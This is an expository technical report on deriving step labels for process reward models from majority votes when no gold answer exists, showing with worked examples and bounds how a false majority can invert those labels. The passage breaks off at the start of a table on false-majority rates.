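# Majority Votes in Place of Answer Checkers: Labeling Reasoning Steps by Agreement

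## What can replace an answer checker when no correct answer is known?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve mathematical problems by writing out their working line by line and then stating an answer. They gain much of this skill through training in which the model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is marked, and the well-marked attempts become more likely in future. The marking normally depends on an answer checker, which is anything outside the model that decides whether a final answer is right, such as a reference answer, a test suite for a computer program, or a proof checker. Many problems have no checker, either because nobody has solved them or because nobody has paid an expert to write down the solution. One substitute is to sample many answers to the same question from the model and treat the most common one as correct.

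Using a majority vote in place of an answer checker is partly circular. The easier case, in which the correct answer is available, shows what the vote has to replace.

### Judging a step and judging an answer

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about how much a family spends at a restaurant. They order one appetizer for 10 dollars and four entrees for 20 dollars each, then tip 20% of the total. A correct solution takes four reasoning steps: the entrees cost 4 × 20 = 80 dollars; all the food costs 80 + 10 = 90; the tip is 20% of 90, which is 18; and the total is 90 + 18 = 108. One solution their model produced leaves out the appetizer, so its remaining steps compute the tip as 20% of 80, which is 16, and the total as 80 + 16 = 96.

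A checker that looks only at final answers compares 96 with 108 and marks the whole solution wrong, including the correct line 4 × 20 = 80. It would also give full marks to a solution that put the tip at 16 instead of 18, then added 90 and 16 and got 108, because the two errors cancel. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) calls such false positives the main weakness of checking final answers. In its experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, reward models trained on judgments of steps beat those trained on outcomes, regardless of the amount of data. According to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), feedback on final answers can get final answers right with less labeling, while feedback on steps, or some approximation of it, helps when the reasoning itself has to be sound.

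A process reward model judges each step of a solution automatically. Developers train it on solutions whose steps are already labeled. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it as a model that takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and returns the probability that the current step is correct. An outcome reward model returns one probability for the whole solution. Developers use process reward models to pick the best of several candidate solutions, or to give a reward after every step during training instead of only at the end. The score is still a prediction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts checks that a program carries out with learned verifiers of this kind, which need step-level supervision and can be gamed.

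People can label reasoning steps reliably, but human annotation is expensive and scales badly, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still notes.

### Step labels from continuations

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way round the annotators. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimated that potential by trial. Cut the solution off after the step, let a language model finish it several times, and count how often the finished solutions end at the gold answer, the reference answer known to be correct. Each such completion is a continuation, or rollout. If $N$ continuations from step $t$ end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and the gold answer is $a^*$, the step label is the share that match:

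$$y_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The restaurant bill example below uses eight continuations per step, as *Math-Shepherd* does, but the results are invented.

| Last step of the partial solution | Final answers of the eight continuations | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| "The entrees cost 80 dollars" | 108 six times, 96 twice | 0.75 |
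| "All the food costs 90 dollars" | 108 seven times, 106 once | 0.875 |
| "The tip is 20% of 80, or 16 dollars" | 96 four times, 106 twice, 108 twice | 0.25 |

The faulty tip does not get a zero, because two continuations went back for the missing appetizer and recomputed it. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, point to these repairs as a source of false positives. How much harm a repair does depends on how one reads the count. The *Math-Shepherd* team also tried an all-or-nothing label, which is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the gold answer, and under that rule the 16-dollar tip passes as a correct step. Sun and colleagues compare the success rate after a step with the success rate from the bare problem and accept the step only if the ratio exceeds 0.5. If the bare problem succeeds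 six times in eight, the faulty tip scores one third and fails. (Their actual estimate weights the continuations by token probabilities; the plain count here is a simplification.)

The labels seem fairly accurate, though the evidence is rather thin. *Math-Shepherd* compared them with human annotations of 160 steps, all from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters wrote four continuations per step, the all-or-nothing label was right for 86% of the steps. Its accuracy fell with more continuations, probably because extra tries make a lucky repair more likely, while the share of successful continuations came closer to the human labels. The resulting process reward model was still useful. When it was used to reward Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, after each step, Mistral's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6%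 to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model, the same Mistral reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

The gold answer is used only in the comparison $a_j = a^*$. Without it, the model can still write eight continuations from the 16-dollar tip, and they still end at 96, 106 and 108 in the same proportions. But nobody can tell that 108 is the answer to count, so the sum cannot be computed. Eliminating step labels does not solve this problem. The method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* uses none, but it rewards a judge for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome is right, which requires somebody to know whether it is.

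### From choosing an answer to training on it

The usual stand-in for the missing $a^*$ comes from a technique with a more modest purpose. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, wanted a better way to choose an answer. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it can draw each token at random from a probability distribution. Repeated runs on one question therefore give different solutions. Self-consistency samples $m$ of them, sets the reasoning aside, and returns the final answer with the most votes:

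$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

When no correct answer is known, the most common final answer among several sampled solutions can take its place. This is called the majority answer, even if its vote share, the fraction of samples that give it, is below one half. The hypothesis was that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect solutions reach different answers. Huang and colleagues show three sampled solutions to a restaurant bill problem, which give 108, 96 and 108, so the majority answer is 108. Without any additional training, Wang and colleagues got 74.4% on GSM8K by voting over 40 samples from Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, compared with 56.5% for a single solution built by taking the likeliest token every time.

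They suggested in closing that votes could produce data for fine-tuning. Later in 2022, Huang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per training question from PaLM-540B, kept every solution that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on those. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, both measured with voting at test time. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, instead trained the model on preference pairs, raising the probability of a solution with the most-voted answer relative to one with the least-voted answer. After two rounds, their Llama-3 8B base model had improved from 41.17% to 63.91% on GSM8K without voting at test time, while a comparable method that used known correct answers reached 64.29%. Prasad and colleagues also used some known answers, for about 800 held-out problems, to tune settings and choose which version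 of the model to keep. In 2025, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with the majority answer. They recomputed that answer from the current model at every update, whereas the earlier work had run only one or a few rounds. *TTRL* (2025) applied the same kind of reward to unlabeled test problems.

In each case the majority answer serves as a pseudo-outcome, meaning that training treats it as the correct answer. A wrong majority answer is called a false majority, and no part of the procedure can detect it. There is still no formal account of when such labels are reliable, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

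### What a 0/1 reward does to a model

The 2025 methods borrow their machinery from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as the newest type of post-training. In the ordinary version, the model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The raw reward is a poor guide by itself, because a 1 means little on a problem that the model nearly always solves. A widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the DeepSeekMath project, therefore scores each solution against the rest of its group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the score, called the group-relative advantage, as the reward minus the group mean,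 divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The update makes a solution's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of the change, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. Earlier algorithms trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the group mean makes the critic unnecessary here.

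When every reward is 0 or 1, let $q$ be the fraction of the group with reward 1, as in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025). Then $\mu = q$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so a rewarded solution has the advantage $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and an unrewarded one has $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Suppose six of eight solutions to the restaurant bill end at 108, the rewarded answer, and two end at 96. The six get +0.58 each and the two get −1.73. If only two had ended at 108 and been rewarded, they would get +1.73 each and the other six −0.58, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. When all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the advantage term of the update. Shafayat and colleagues define the advantage as reward minus average reward, without the division, which changes the sizes but not the signs.

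All tokens in a solution share the same advantage, so the correct line 4 × 20 = 80 loses probability along with the faulty tip that follows it. Rewarding steps individually is one way to make the training signal more precise.

The formula works the same way wherever the reference answer comes from, so the majority answer can be used instead, and $q$ becomes the vote share. If six of the eight solutions end at the wrong answer, 96, each of them gets +0.58, and the two correct solutions get −1.73 each. The update then moves the model away from the right answer.

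### Agreement and token-level confidence

Votes are not the only signal that a model can supply about its own answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, separate rewards based on agreement across samples from rewards based on certainty, which come from the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens as it wrote. A typical certainty reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in a solution:

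$$r = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model assigned to token $t$, given the problem and the earlier tokens. Another score is the negative entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Either score can be computed from a single solution, whereas a vote needs several solutions and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Such a rule is trivial for a number like 108 and much harder for a paragraph of prose.

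A solution can have a low token probability and a high vote share, or the reverse. A model may spread its probability over many phrasings, starting some solutions with the appetizer and others with the entrees, and still get 108 every time. It may also write a fluent wrong solution in which each token is likely given the ones before, while most of its other samples end at different answers. The terminology in the literature can blur this difference, since Huang and colleagues use "confidence" for the vote share.

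Wang and colleagues compared plain vote counting with probability-weighted voting on GSM8K, though only with PaLM-540B and without fine-tuning. Weighting each vote by its solution's length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% accuracy, almost the same as the 74.4% from plain counting. The weights hardly changed the vote because the model gave all its solutions nearly equal probabilities. They took this as a sign that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. They also tried choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest average probability, regardless of how many there were. That rule got 22.1%, far worse than taking a single solution, presumably because one stray answer with a slightly higher score could beat an answer that thirty samples shared.

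## How does a majority answer become a label for a single reasoning step?

*Math-Shepherd* labels a step with the share of its continuations that end at the gold answer. When the gold answer is unknown, the majority answer can replace it. A developer samples, say, 16 full solutions to one problem and takes the most common final answer as $\hat{a}$. The developer then splits a solution into steps, for instance at line breaks, and samples $N$ continuations from the end of each step. The step's label is the share of these continuations that end at $\hat{a}$.

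Most of the computation goes into generating the continuations. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) count 80 continuations for a ten-step solution, at eight per step. Labeling all 16 solutions at that rate would take 1,280 continuations, compared with 16 samples for the vote itself.

The vote happens once per problem, so the winning answer is the target for every step of every solution. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two sources of error in the vote. The first is that the model's most probable answer may be wrong, in which case drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick it. The second is that the sample may happen to favor a different answer, which becomes less likely as the sample grows.

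### One vote per problem or a fresh vote after each step

The developer could also vote again after every step and use the share of that step's continuations that reach their most common answer as the label. This changes what the label measures, because the share shows how much the continuations agree, regardless of which answer they agree on.

In the restaurant example, the majority answer for the whole problem is 108, so the faulty 16-dollar tip keeps its label of 0.25. A fresh vote among the tip's continuations picks 96, where half of them end, so the label is 0.5. If the next line adds 80 and 16, nearly every continuation will end at 96 and the fresh label will approach 1, although the solution is now harder to correct. On the same continuations, a fresh vote can never give a lower label than the single vote, because the leading answer's share is at least as large as any other answer's.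 Fresh labels tend to rise toward the end of a solution, whether the solution is right or wrong, because less remains to be decided.

Some search methods nevertheless use such scores. They grow a tree of partial solutions and sample more from the branches that score well. *Socratic-MCTS* (2025), a method for questions about images, samples several continuations at a node, weights their answers by confidence, and takes the answer with the largest total weight. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, use the confidence of a majority vote as the reward at the end of a path, then add that reward to the score of each step on the path. They had found that small models' ratings of their own intermediate steps were close to random.

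With 32 rounds of search, Qi and colleagues' system raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.51% to 63.91%. That gain comes from the whole system, which also lets the model rephrase the question or answer a sub-question again, and uses a second small model to complete each solution from a partial copy and see whether it arrives at the same answer. Qi and colleagues added this check because they could not find a single score that reliably picked out a correct solution. The vote-based rewards may well have helped guide the search, but they were not good enough to choose the final solution.

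### How a false majority inverts step labels

A single vote per problem at least means that every step is judged against the same answer, but this becomes a drawback when that answer is wrong. The derivation below and the numbers in its example are original to this report.

Let $q^*(s)$ be the probability that a continuation from step $s$ reaches the gold answer, and $q(s)$ the probability that it reaches the majority answer. If the majority answer is correct, these are the same quantity, and the vote gives exactly the labels that the gold answer would have given on the same continuations. If the majority is false, they are the probabilities of two events that exclude each other, because a continuation has only one final answer. Therefore

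$$q(s) + q^*(s) \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q(s) \le 1 - q^*(s).$$

If the model usually reaches the right answer from a step, so that $q^*(s)$ is above 1/2, the step's label must be below 1/2. The maximum label falls as $q^*(s)$ rises. If 90% of continuations reach the gold answer, for example, the label can be at most 0.1. The same inequality holds for shares counted from any number of continuations, so it does not depend on sampling luck.

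The inequality is weaker for bad steps. A step with $q^*(s) = 0.1$ can score as high as 0.9, but only if all its incorrect continuations end at the wrong answer that won the vote. If they are spread over other answers, the step correctly scores low. The gap between $q(s)$ and $1 - q^*(s)$ is the share of continuations that end at neither the correct answer nor the majority answer.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 18. Of 16 sampled solutions, seven answer 12, four answer 18, and the other five each give a different answer. The majority answer is 12, with a vote share of about 0.44. The table shows five steps from solutions to this problem, each with eight continuations.

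| Step | Answers of the eight continuations | Share reaching 18 (gold label) | Share reaching 12 (vote label) | Any reach 18? | Any reach 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 12 three times, 18 twice, others three times | 0.25 | 0.375 | yes | yes |
| Sound step | 18 six times, 12 once, another once | 0.75 | 0.125 | yes | yes |
| Sound step that settles the solution | 18 eight times | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
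| Faulty step leading to 12 | 12 seven times, another once | 0 | 0.875 | no | yes |
| Faulty step leading elsewhere | others eight times | 0 | 0 | no | no |

The sound step in the second row drops from 0.75 to 0.125, while the faulty step leading to 12 rises from 0 to 0.875. A process reward model trained on these labels would learn to score the faulty step higher than the sound one. The label is completely inverted for the sound step that settles the solution, which a good reward model should score highest.

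The false majority barely changes the labels in the remaining two rows. Restating the question doesn't make any answer more likely, so the continuations from that step spread over the answers much as the original samples did, and the step gets a fairly low label from either source. The faulty step that leads to a different wrong answer gets zero from both. The damage therefore depends on how many of the model's mistakes lead to the same wrong answer.

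A fresh vote after each step would not fix this. The sound step would get a label of 0.75 and the faulty step leading to 12 would get 0.875, so the faulty step would still get the higher label, though by a smaller margin.

The result of the single vote also depends somewhat on chance here. If the 16 samples reflected the model's true probabilities, and the stray answers stayed too rare to matter, 18 would get more votes than 12 in about one of every seven new sets of 16. All the labels in the vote column would then change to match the gold column, even though the model and the steps stayed the same.

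### What happens when shares become verdicts

Developers can train on the shares directly, as soft labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) does this with gold answers, using each share as the target probability for a process reward model. The reasoning is that estimates near 0 or 1 then give strong training signals, while uncertain ones near 0.5 give weak ones. This does not help when the majority answer is wrong, because labels such as 0.125 and 0.875 are far from 0.5 and still give strong signals.

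Others turn the share into a yes-or-no label. *ReARTeR* (2025), a system that looks up documents while it reasons, accepts a step if more than half of the step's continuations succeed. Under that threshold, a step can't be accepted under both the gold answer and a false majority answer, since more than half of its continuations would have to reach each one. The two labels can agree only when both are rejections, as they are for the restated question and for the faulty step that leads to another answer.

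The all-or-nothing rule accepts a step if any continuation reaches the target, so it accepts the sound step with either target. When the target is the false majority answer, 12, it does so only because one continuation from the sound step went wrong and reached 12. If each continuation has a one-in-eight chance of reaching 12, at least one of eight will do so with probability $1 - (7/8)^8$, or about 66%. With 16 continuations the figure is 88%. Sampling more continuations therefore makes the rule reject fewer sound steps, but the rule also accepts the faulty step leading to 12, so both steps get the same label. It also still rejects the sound step that settles the solution, because no continuation from that step ends at 12.

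This last error matters for methods that look only for the first faulty step in a solution. Sun and colleagues find that step with a kind of binary search, testing a step near the middle and then moving earlier or later depending on the result. This takes 64.39% less annotation work than testing the steps in order. They search only solutions whose final answer is wrong. With 12 as the target, the four solutions that answer 18 count as wrong, so they are searched too. The search will tend to mark as faulty the step after which continuations stop reaching 12, which may be the step where the solution gets the problem right.

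### Noise that continuation labels carry even with gold answers

A false majority can make a step label wrong, but continuation labels are noisy even when the gold answer is known, because they measure how the model does after a step rather than whether the step is correct. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) therefore collects two labels for each step: whether it is correct, as judged by a separate large model, DeepSeek-V3, and its chance of leading to a correct final answer, estimated from continuations.

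Ding and colleagues studied label noise on ProcessBench, 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. They used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to generate eight continuations per step. Sometimes a model cannot finish a problem even from a correct partial solution, so the label puts the first error too early. This happened mainly on problems the model seldom solved. A model may also correct an error as it continues, so the label puts the first error too late. These late labels were concentrated on problems the model often solved for the stronger Qwen models, but were spread more evenly for Llama. Overall, labels were less noisy on problems a model often solved.

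The labels can be quite noisy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the all-or-nothing rule on human-labeled steps from PRM800K, the collection behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*. With gold answers and seven Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the rule matched the human labels on 61.0% to 66.5% of the steps. These figures are far below *Math-Shepherd*'s 86% on grade-school problems and are probably the better guide to harder mathematics. Size did not help, since the 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.1%, below both 1.5-billion-parameter models. Even the human labels depended to some extent on known answers, because *Let's Verify Step by Step* gave its annotators the correct final answers to help them clear up their misunderstandings.

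This ordinary noise varies from step to step with the model's ability to finish or repair a solution, whereas a false majority changes the target for every step of a problem at once. The difference also matters for theory, because *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats wrong labels as independent random flips with a rate below one half. The paper uses this assumption to explain why steps with only one or two successes among 16 continuations make poor positive examples. Such steps often succeed by accident, and their labels act like flipped ones.

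In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, training worked best on solutions that mixed correct and incorrect steps, provided that the correct steps had reasonably high success shares. But label flips caused by a false majority are not independent, and on a single problem they can outnumber the correct labels. In that case, a high success share does not indicate reliability. The effect on a whole dataset depends on how often majorities are false, and *Tempo-Zero* (2026) found them wrong for about half of its questions about videos.

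The usual remedies for ordinary noise rely on the gold answer too. *SCAN* treats labels as more reliable on problems that the model often solves. For steps near a suspected error, it divides the success share by the share of full solutions that reach the gold answer and caps the result at 1, so that a weak model doesn't mark down every step on a hard problem. In the example, with the gold answer as the target, the sound step gets 0.75 divided by 0.25, capped at 1, and the faulty step leading to 12 stays at 0. With the majority answer as the target, the divisor becomes the vote share, 7/16. The sound step then gets about 0.29, and the correction pushes the faulty step's label to the maximum of 1. The relative threshold of Sun and colleagues fails for the same reason, since both parts of the ratio now count the wrong answer.

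Xie and colleagues try to reduce the false positives with a language model that reads each successful continuation and stops counting it in the step's favor if it explicitly corrects that step. A 14-billion-parameter judge raised label accuracy to as much as 71.0%. With a false majority, however, a continuation is successful if it ends at 12, and one that reached 12 by "correcting" a sound step would also stop counting. The sound step's label could then fall from 0.125 to 0. None of these remedies was designed for false majorities, so this is not a criticism of how they perform with known answers.

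### Copying the outcome to every step

Another method uses much less compute because it generates no continuations. It marks every step of a solution as correct if the final answer is correct and as wrong otherwise. The labels are crude, because one late mistake gets all the correct steps before it marked wrong. The hope is that similar correct steps will also appear in many successful solutions, so a process reward model will learn to discount the occasional bad labels.

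Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, add a way for the model to avoid committing itself. Their process reward model divides its probability for each step among "right", "wrong" and a third class called "buffer":

$$p_t^{r} + p_t^{w} + p_t^{b} = 1$$

The idea of a buffer comes from the neutral label in PRM800K, which human annotators gave to steps that were correct but did not advance the solution. *FreePRM* uses its buffer more broadly, for steps whose correctness cannot be inferred from the outcome. Training pushes $p_t^{r} + \beta_t p_t^{b}$ toward 1 if the copied label is "right", and $p_t^{w} + \beta_t p_t^{b}$ toward 1 if it is "wrong". The factor $\beta_t$ is 1 with probability $p_t^{b}$ and 0 otherwise.

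Suppose a faulty step is labeled "right" because a later step corrected the error, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.1 for right, 0.6 for wrong and 0.3 for buffer. Without the buffer, the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30. When the buffer counts, the loss is $-\ln(0.1 + 0.3)$, or 0.92, so the model is penalized less for correctly treating the step as probably wrong. The random factor is necessary because, if the buffer always counted, the model might put all its probability there and learn nothing.

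The last step gets no buffer, and it gets extra weight in the loss, because its correctness is closely tied to the outcome. ProcessBench scores are F1 scores, which combine accuracy in finding the first error with accuracy in recognizing error-free solutions. In a test with 20% of the training data, plain copying had an average F1 of 28.5. The buffer raised it to 34.3, and extra weight on the last step raised it to 49.1. With all the data, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 53.0, compared with 28.9 for the same base model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s continuation labels and 56.5 for one trained on human labels. Copied labels can therefore work better than continuation labels, which take far more computation to produce, at least when the training method accounts for the noise in the copied labels.

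But *FreePRM* starts from true outcomes, so it still needs an answer checker even though it needs no step labels. If the majority answer supplied the outcomes in the example, every step of the seven solutions that answer 12 would count as right, and every step of the four correct solutions would count as wrong. Only the five solutions with other wrong answers would keep their correct labels. The buffer might reduce the effect of these errors on the earlier steps, but not on the last step, where the seven solutions state the wrong answer and the training would mark it as right with extra weight. The *FreePRM* experiments do not test whether the gains from having many easily obtained labels would outweigh such errors.

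### Evidence from final answers

No published study seems to report how often step labels derived from a majority vote agree with human judgments of the steps. The closest is Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, who use vote-based scores to steer a model while it writes. At several points in a solution, their method generates $M$ candidate next passages and writes $K$ completions from each. A completion earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority vote and 0 if it does not. The method then scores each candidate by averaging $\exp(r/\lambda)$ over its completions, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ controls how strongly rewards affect the choice. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average reduces to

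$$1 + \hat{y}\,(e^{1/\lambda} - 1),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the share of completions that match the vote. This is the vote-based step label on a different scale. The method picks the next passage at random, with probabilities proportional to these scores.

The steering raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, from 60.0% to 72.4%, while Best-of-N, which chooses among finished solutions, reached 65.2%. The two methods were nearly level on GSM8K, with 94.24% for the steering and 94.09% for Best-of-N. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the steering was slightly behind, at 38.38% against 38.89%. Li, Zhang and colleagues also compared several rewards that need no gold answer, including token confidence and entropy, and found that agreement with the vote came closest to the true reward.

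These results are encouraging, but they don't show how accurate the individual scores are. A search can improve its final answers if good passages score higher on most problems, even if bad passages score higher on the rest. Measuring the accuracy would not be hard. One could take the human-labeled steps in PRM800K or ProcessBench, label each step by checking its continuations against the gold answer and then against the majority answer, and report the accuracy separately for problems with correct and false majorities. The gold-answer labels would show how much error the method has even with the right answer, and the difference between the two sets would show how much the vote adds.

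*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a step scorer without any final answer, true or voted. The method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and reads the probability that a language model gives each sign. It does this for several solutions at once, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and trains a process reward model to find the error positions that are most probable under the language model. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it reached F1 scores on ProcessBench of 58.3 for the GSM8K problems and 39.8 for the hardest set, Omni-MATH. *FreePRM*, which used true outcomes and a smaller model specialized in mathematics, reached 74.2 and 40.1. The true outcomes may have helped a good deal on the easy problems and very little on the hard ones, though the comparison is rough because the base models differ. A wrong vote cannot invert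 the labels of a scorer trained without votes, but the language model's mistaken judgments of the steps can still mislead it.

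## When is the most common answer the correct one?

The usual argument for trusting a vote is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter is, and its chance of being right rises toward 1 as more voters join. With $p = 0.6$, a jury of 15 is right about 79% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that under these conditions, if both options are equally likely beforehand, no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors. If $p$ is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls toward 0 as more voters join.

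*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions: there are exactly two options, everyone votes, and the voters are independent, equally competent and right more often than not. Repeated samples from one model meet some of these conditions rather well. On a given problem, they are independent draws from the same distribution, so they are equally competent and do not influence one another. But nothing guarantees that they are right more often than not. Jurors who have weighed the evidence separately may make different mistakes, whereas samples from one model all reflect the same training and the same systematic errors. Sampling a model 64 times therefore gives a precise estimate of how often it produces each answer, but the most common answer may still be wrong.

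$p$ has to exceed one half on each problem, so a good average score isn't enough. With enough samples, voting would take a model that is right 60% of the time on every problem close to 100%. But a model that is always right on 60% of problems and always wrong on the rest would stay at 60% however many samples it drew.

### How many samples a small lead needs

Most mathematical problems have many possible answers, so $p$ does not have to exceed one half; the correct answer only has to be more probable than each wrong one. In an example from *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), the correct answer appears in 20% of the samples and still wins because the other 80% are all different. Whether a vote succeeds therefore depends both on how many samples are correct and on which responses agree with one another, as Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *Which Answers Agree?*. If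 40% of the samples are correct, the vote is right when the most common wrong answer has 30%, and wrong when the other 60% all agree.

Let the correct answer have probability $p_1$ and a wrong rival the smaller probability $p_2$. Score each sample $+1$ if it gives the rival, $-1$ if it gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The rival ties or wins if the total $S$ over $n$ samples is at least zero. For any $\lambda > 0$, the quantity $e^{\lambda S}$ is at least 1 whenever that happens, so the probability of a tie or a win cannot exceed its expected value. Because the samples are independent, this expected value is a product of $n$ equal factors:

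$$P(S \ge 0) \le \left(p_2 e^{\lambda} + p_1 e^{-\lambda} + 1 - p_1 - p_2\right)^n$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $e^{\lambda} = \sqrt{p_1/p_2}$, which gives

$$P(\text{rival ties or wins}) \le \left(1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2\right)^n.$$

The table applies the bound to a correct answer with probability 0.40 and a rival with probability 0.30. Because the bound is quite loose for small samples, the last column estimates the actual probability with a normal approximation.

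| Samples | Bound on the rival's chance to tie or win | Approximate actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 89% | 37% |
| 64 | 63% | 19% |
| 256 | 16% | 3% |
| 1,024 | 0.06% | below 0.01% |

With several rivals, the chance that any of them ties or wins is at most the sum of their separate bounds. A lead of ten percentage points takes hundreds of samples to establish reliably, and the experiments described so far mostly used between 8 and 64. Wide leads take far fewer samples. If the correct answer has probability 0.60 and its rival 0.10, the chance that the rival ties or wins is at most 2.3% with 16 samples.

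If the wrong answer instead has probability 0.40 and the correct one 0.30, the numbers in the table stay the same, but they are now the correct answer's chances of tying or winning. That chance is still more than one in three with 16 samples but practically zero with 1,024, so drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

### Bias and bad luck

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* combines its two sources of vote error, a wrong most-probable answer and an unlucky sample, in a formula for problems with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that a vote over $m$ samples picks the other answer. The probability $U$ that the vote is wrong is then

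$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V.$$

When $B = 0$, this reduces to $U = V$, so the vote fails only through bad luck. When $B = 1$, it becomes $U = 1 - V$, and only luck can produce a correct label. If $\rho$ is the probability that a single sample is correct, then

$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.6$, the bound on $V$ is 53% with 32 samples and 0.6% with 256. The bounds are the same for $\rho = 0.4$, but $V$ is then the chance of getting the right label. Over a set of problems, none of them too evenly split, the error rate of the vote approaches $\alpha$, the fraction of problems on which the most probable answer is wrong, as the number of samples grows. More sampling reduces the errors due to chance but does not change $\alpha$.

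This also explains why adding votes can lower accuracy on a benchmark. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work that found accuracy both rising and falling as the number of samples grew, and attributed this to a mixture of easy and hard questions. A correct answer with a wide lead wins after a handful of samples, while one that trails narrowly can win by chance at first but eventually loses as more samples are added. A benchmark with enough questions of both kinds will therefore show an early gain followed by a slow loss.

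*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting makes a correct answer less likely on individual problems. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each gave 64 answers to every question in GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA with 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over the 64 samples instead of taking one raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average still rose because the gains, though fewer, were sometimes very large, up to 70 percentage points. If these votes were used as pseudo-outcomes, a single random sample would be more likely than the vote to give the right label on most of the problems.

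### How often the majority is wrong

The rate of false majorities varies greatly with problem difficulty. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a 16-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on three benchmarks. In order of increasing difficulty, they are MATH-500, AMC problems from American school competitions, and the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Kaihua Ding collected 50 samples per question from three OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond and on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The table converts the accuracies from both papers, and Bahuguna's, into the share of questions with a false majority.

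| Model | Samples | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA Diamond | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
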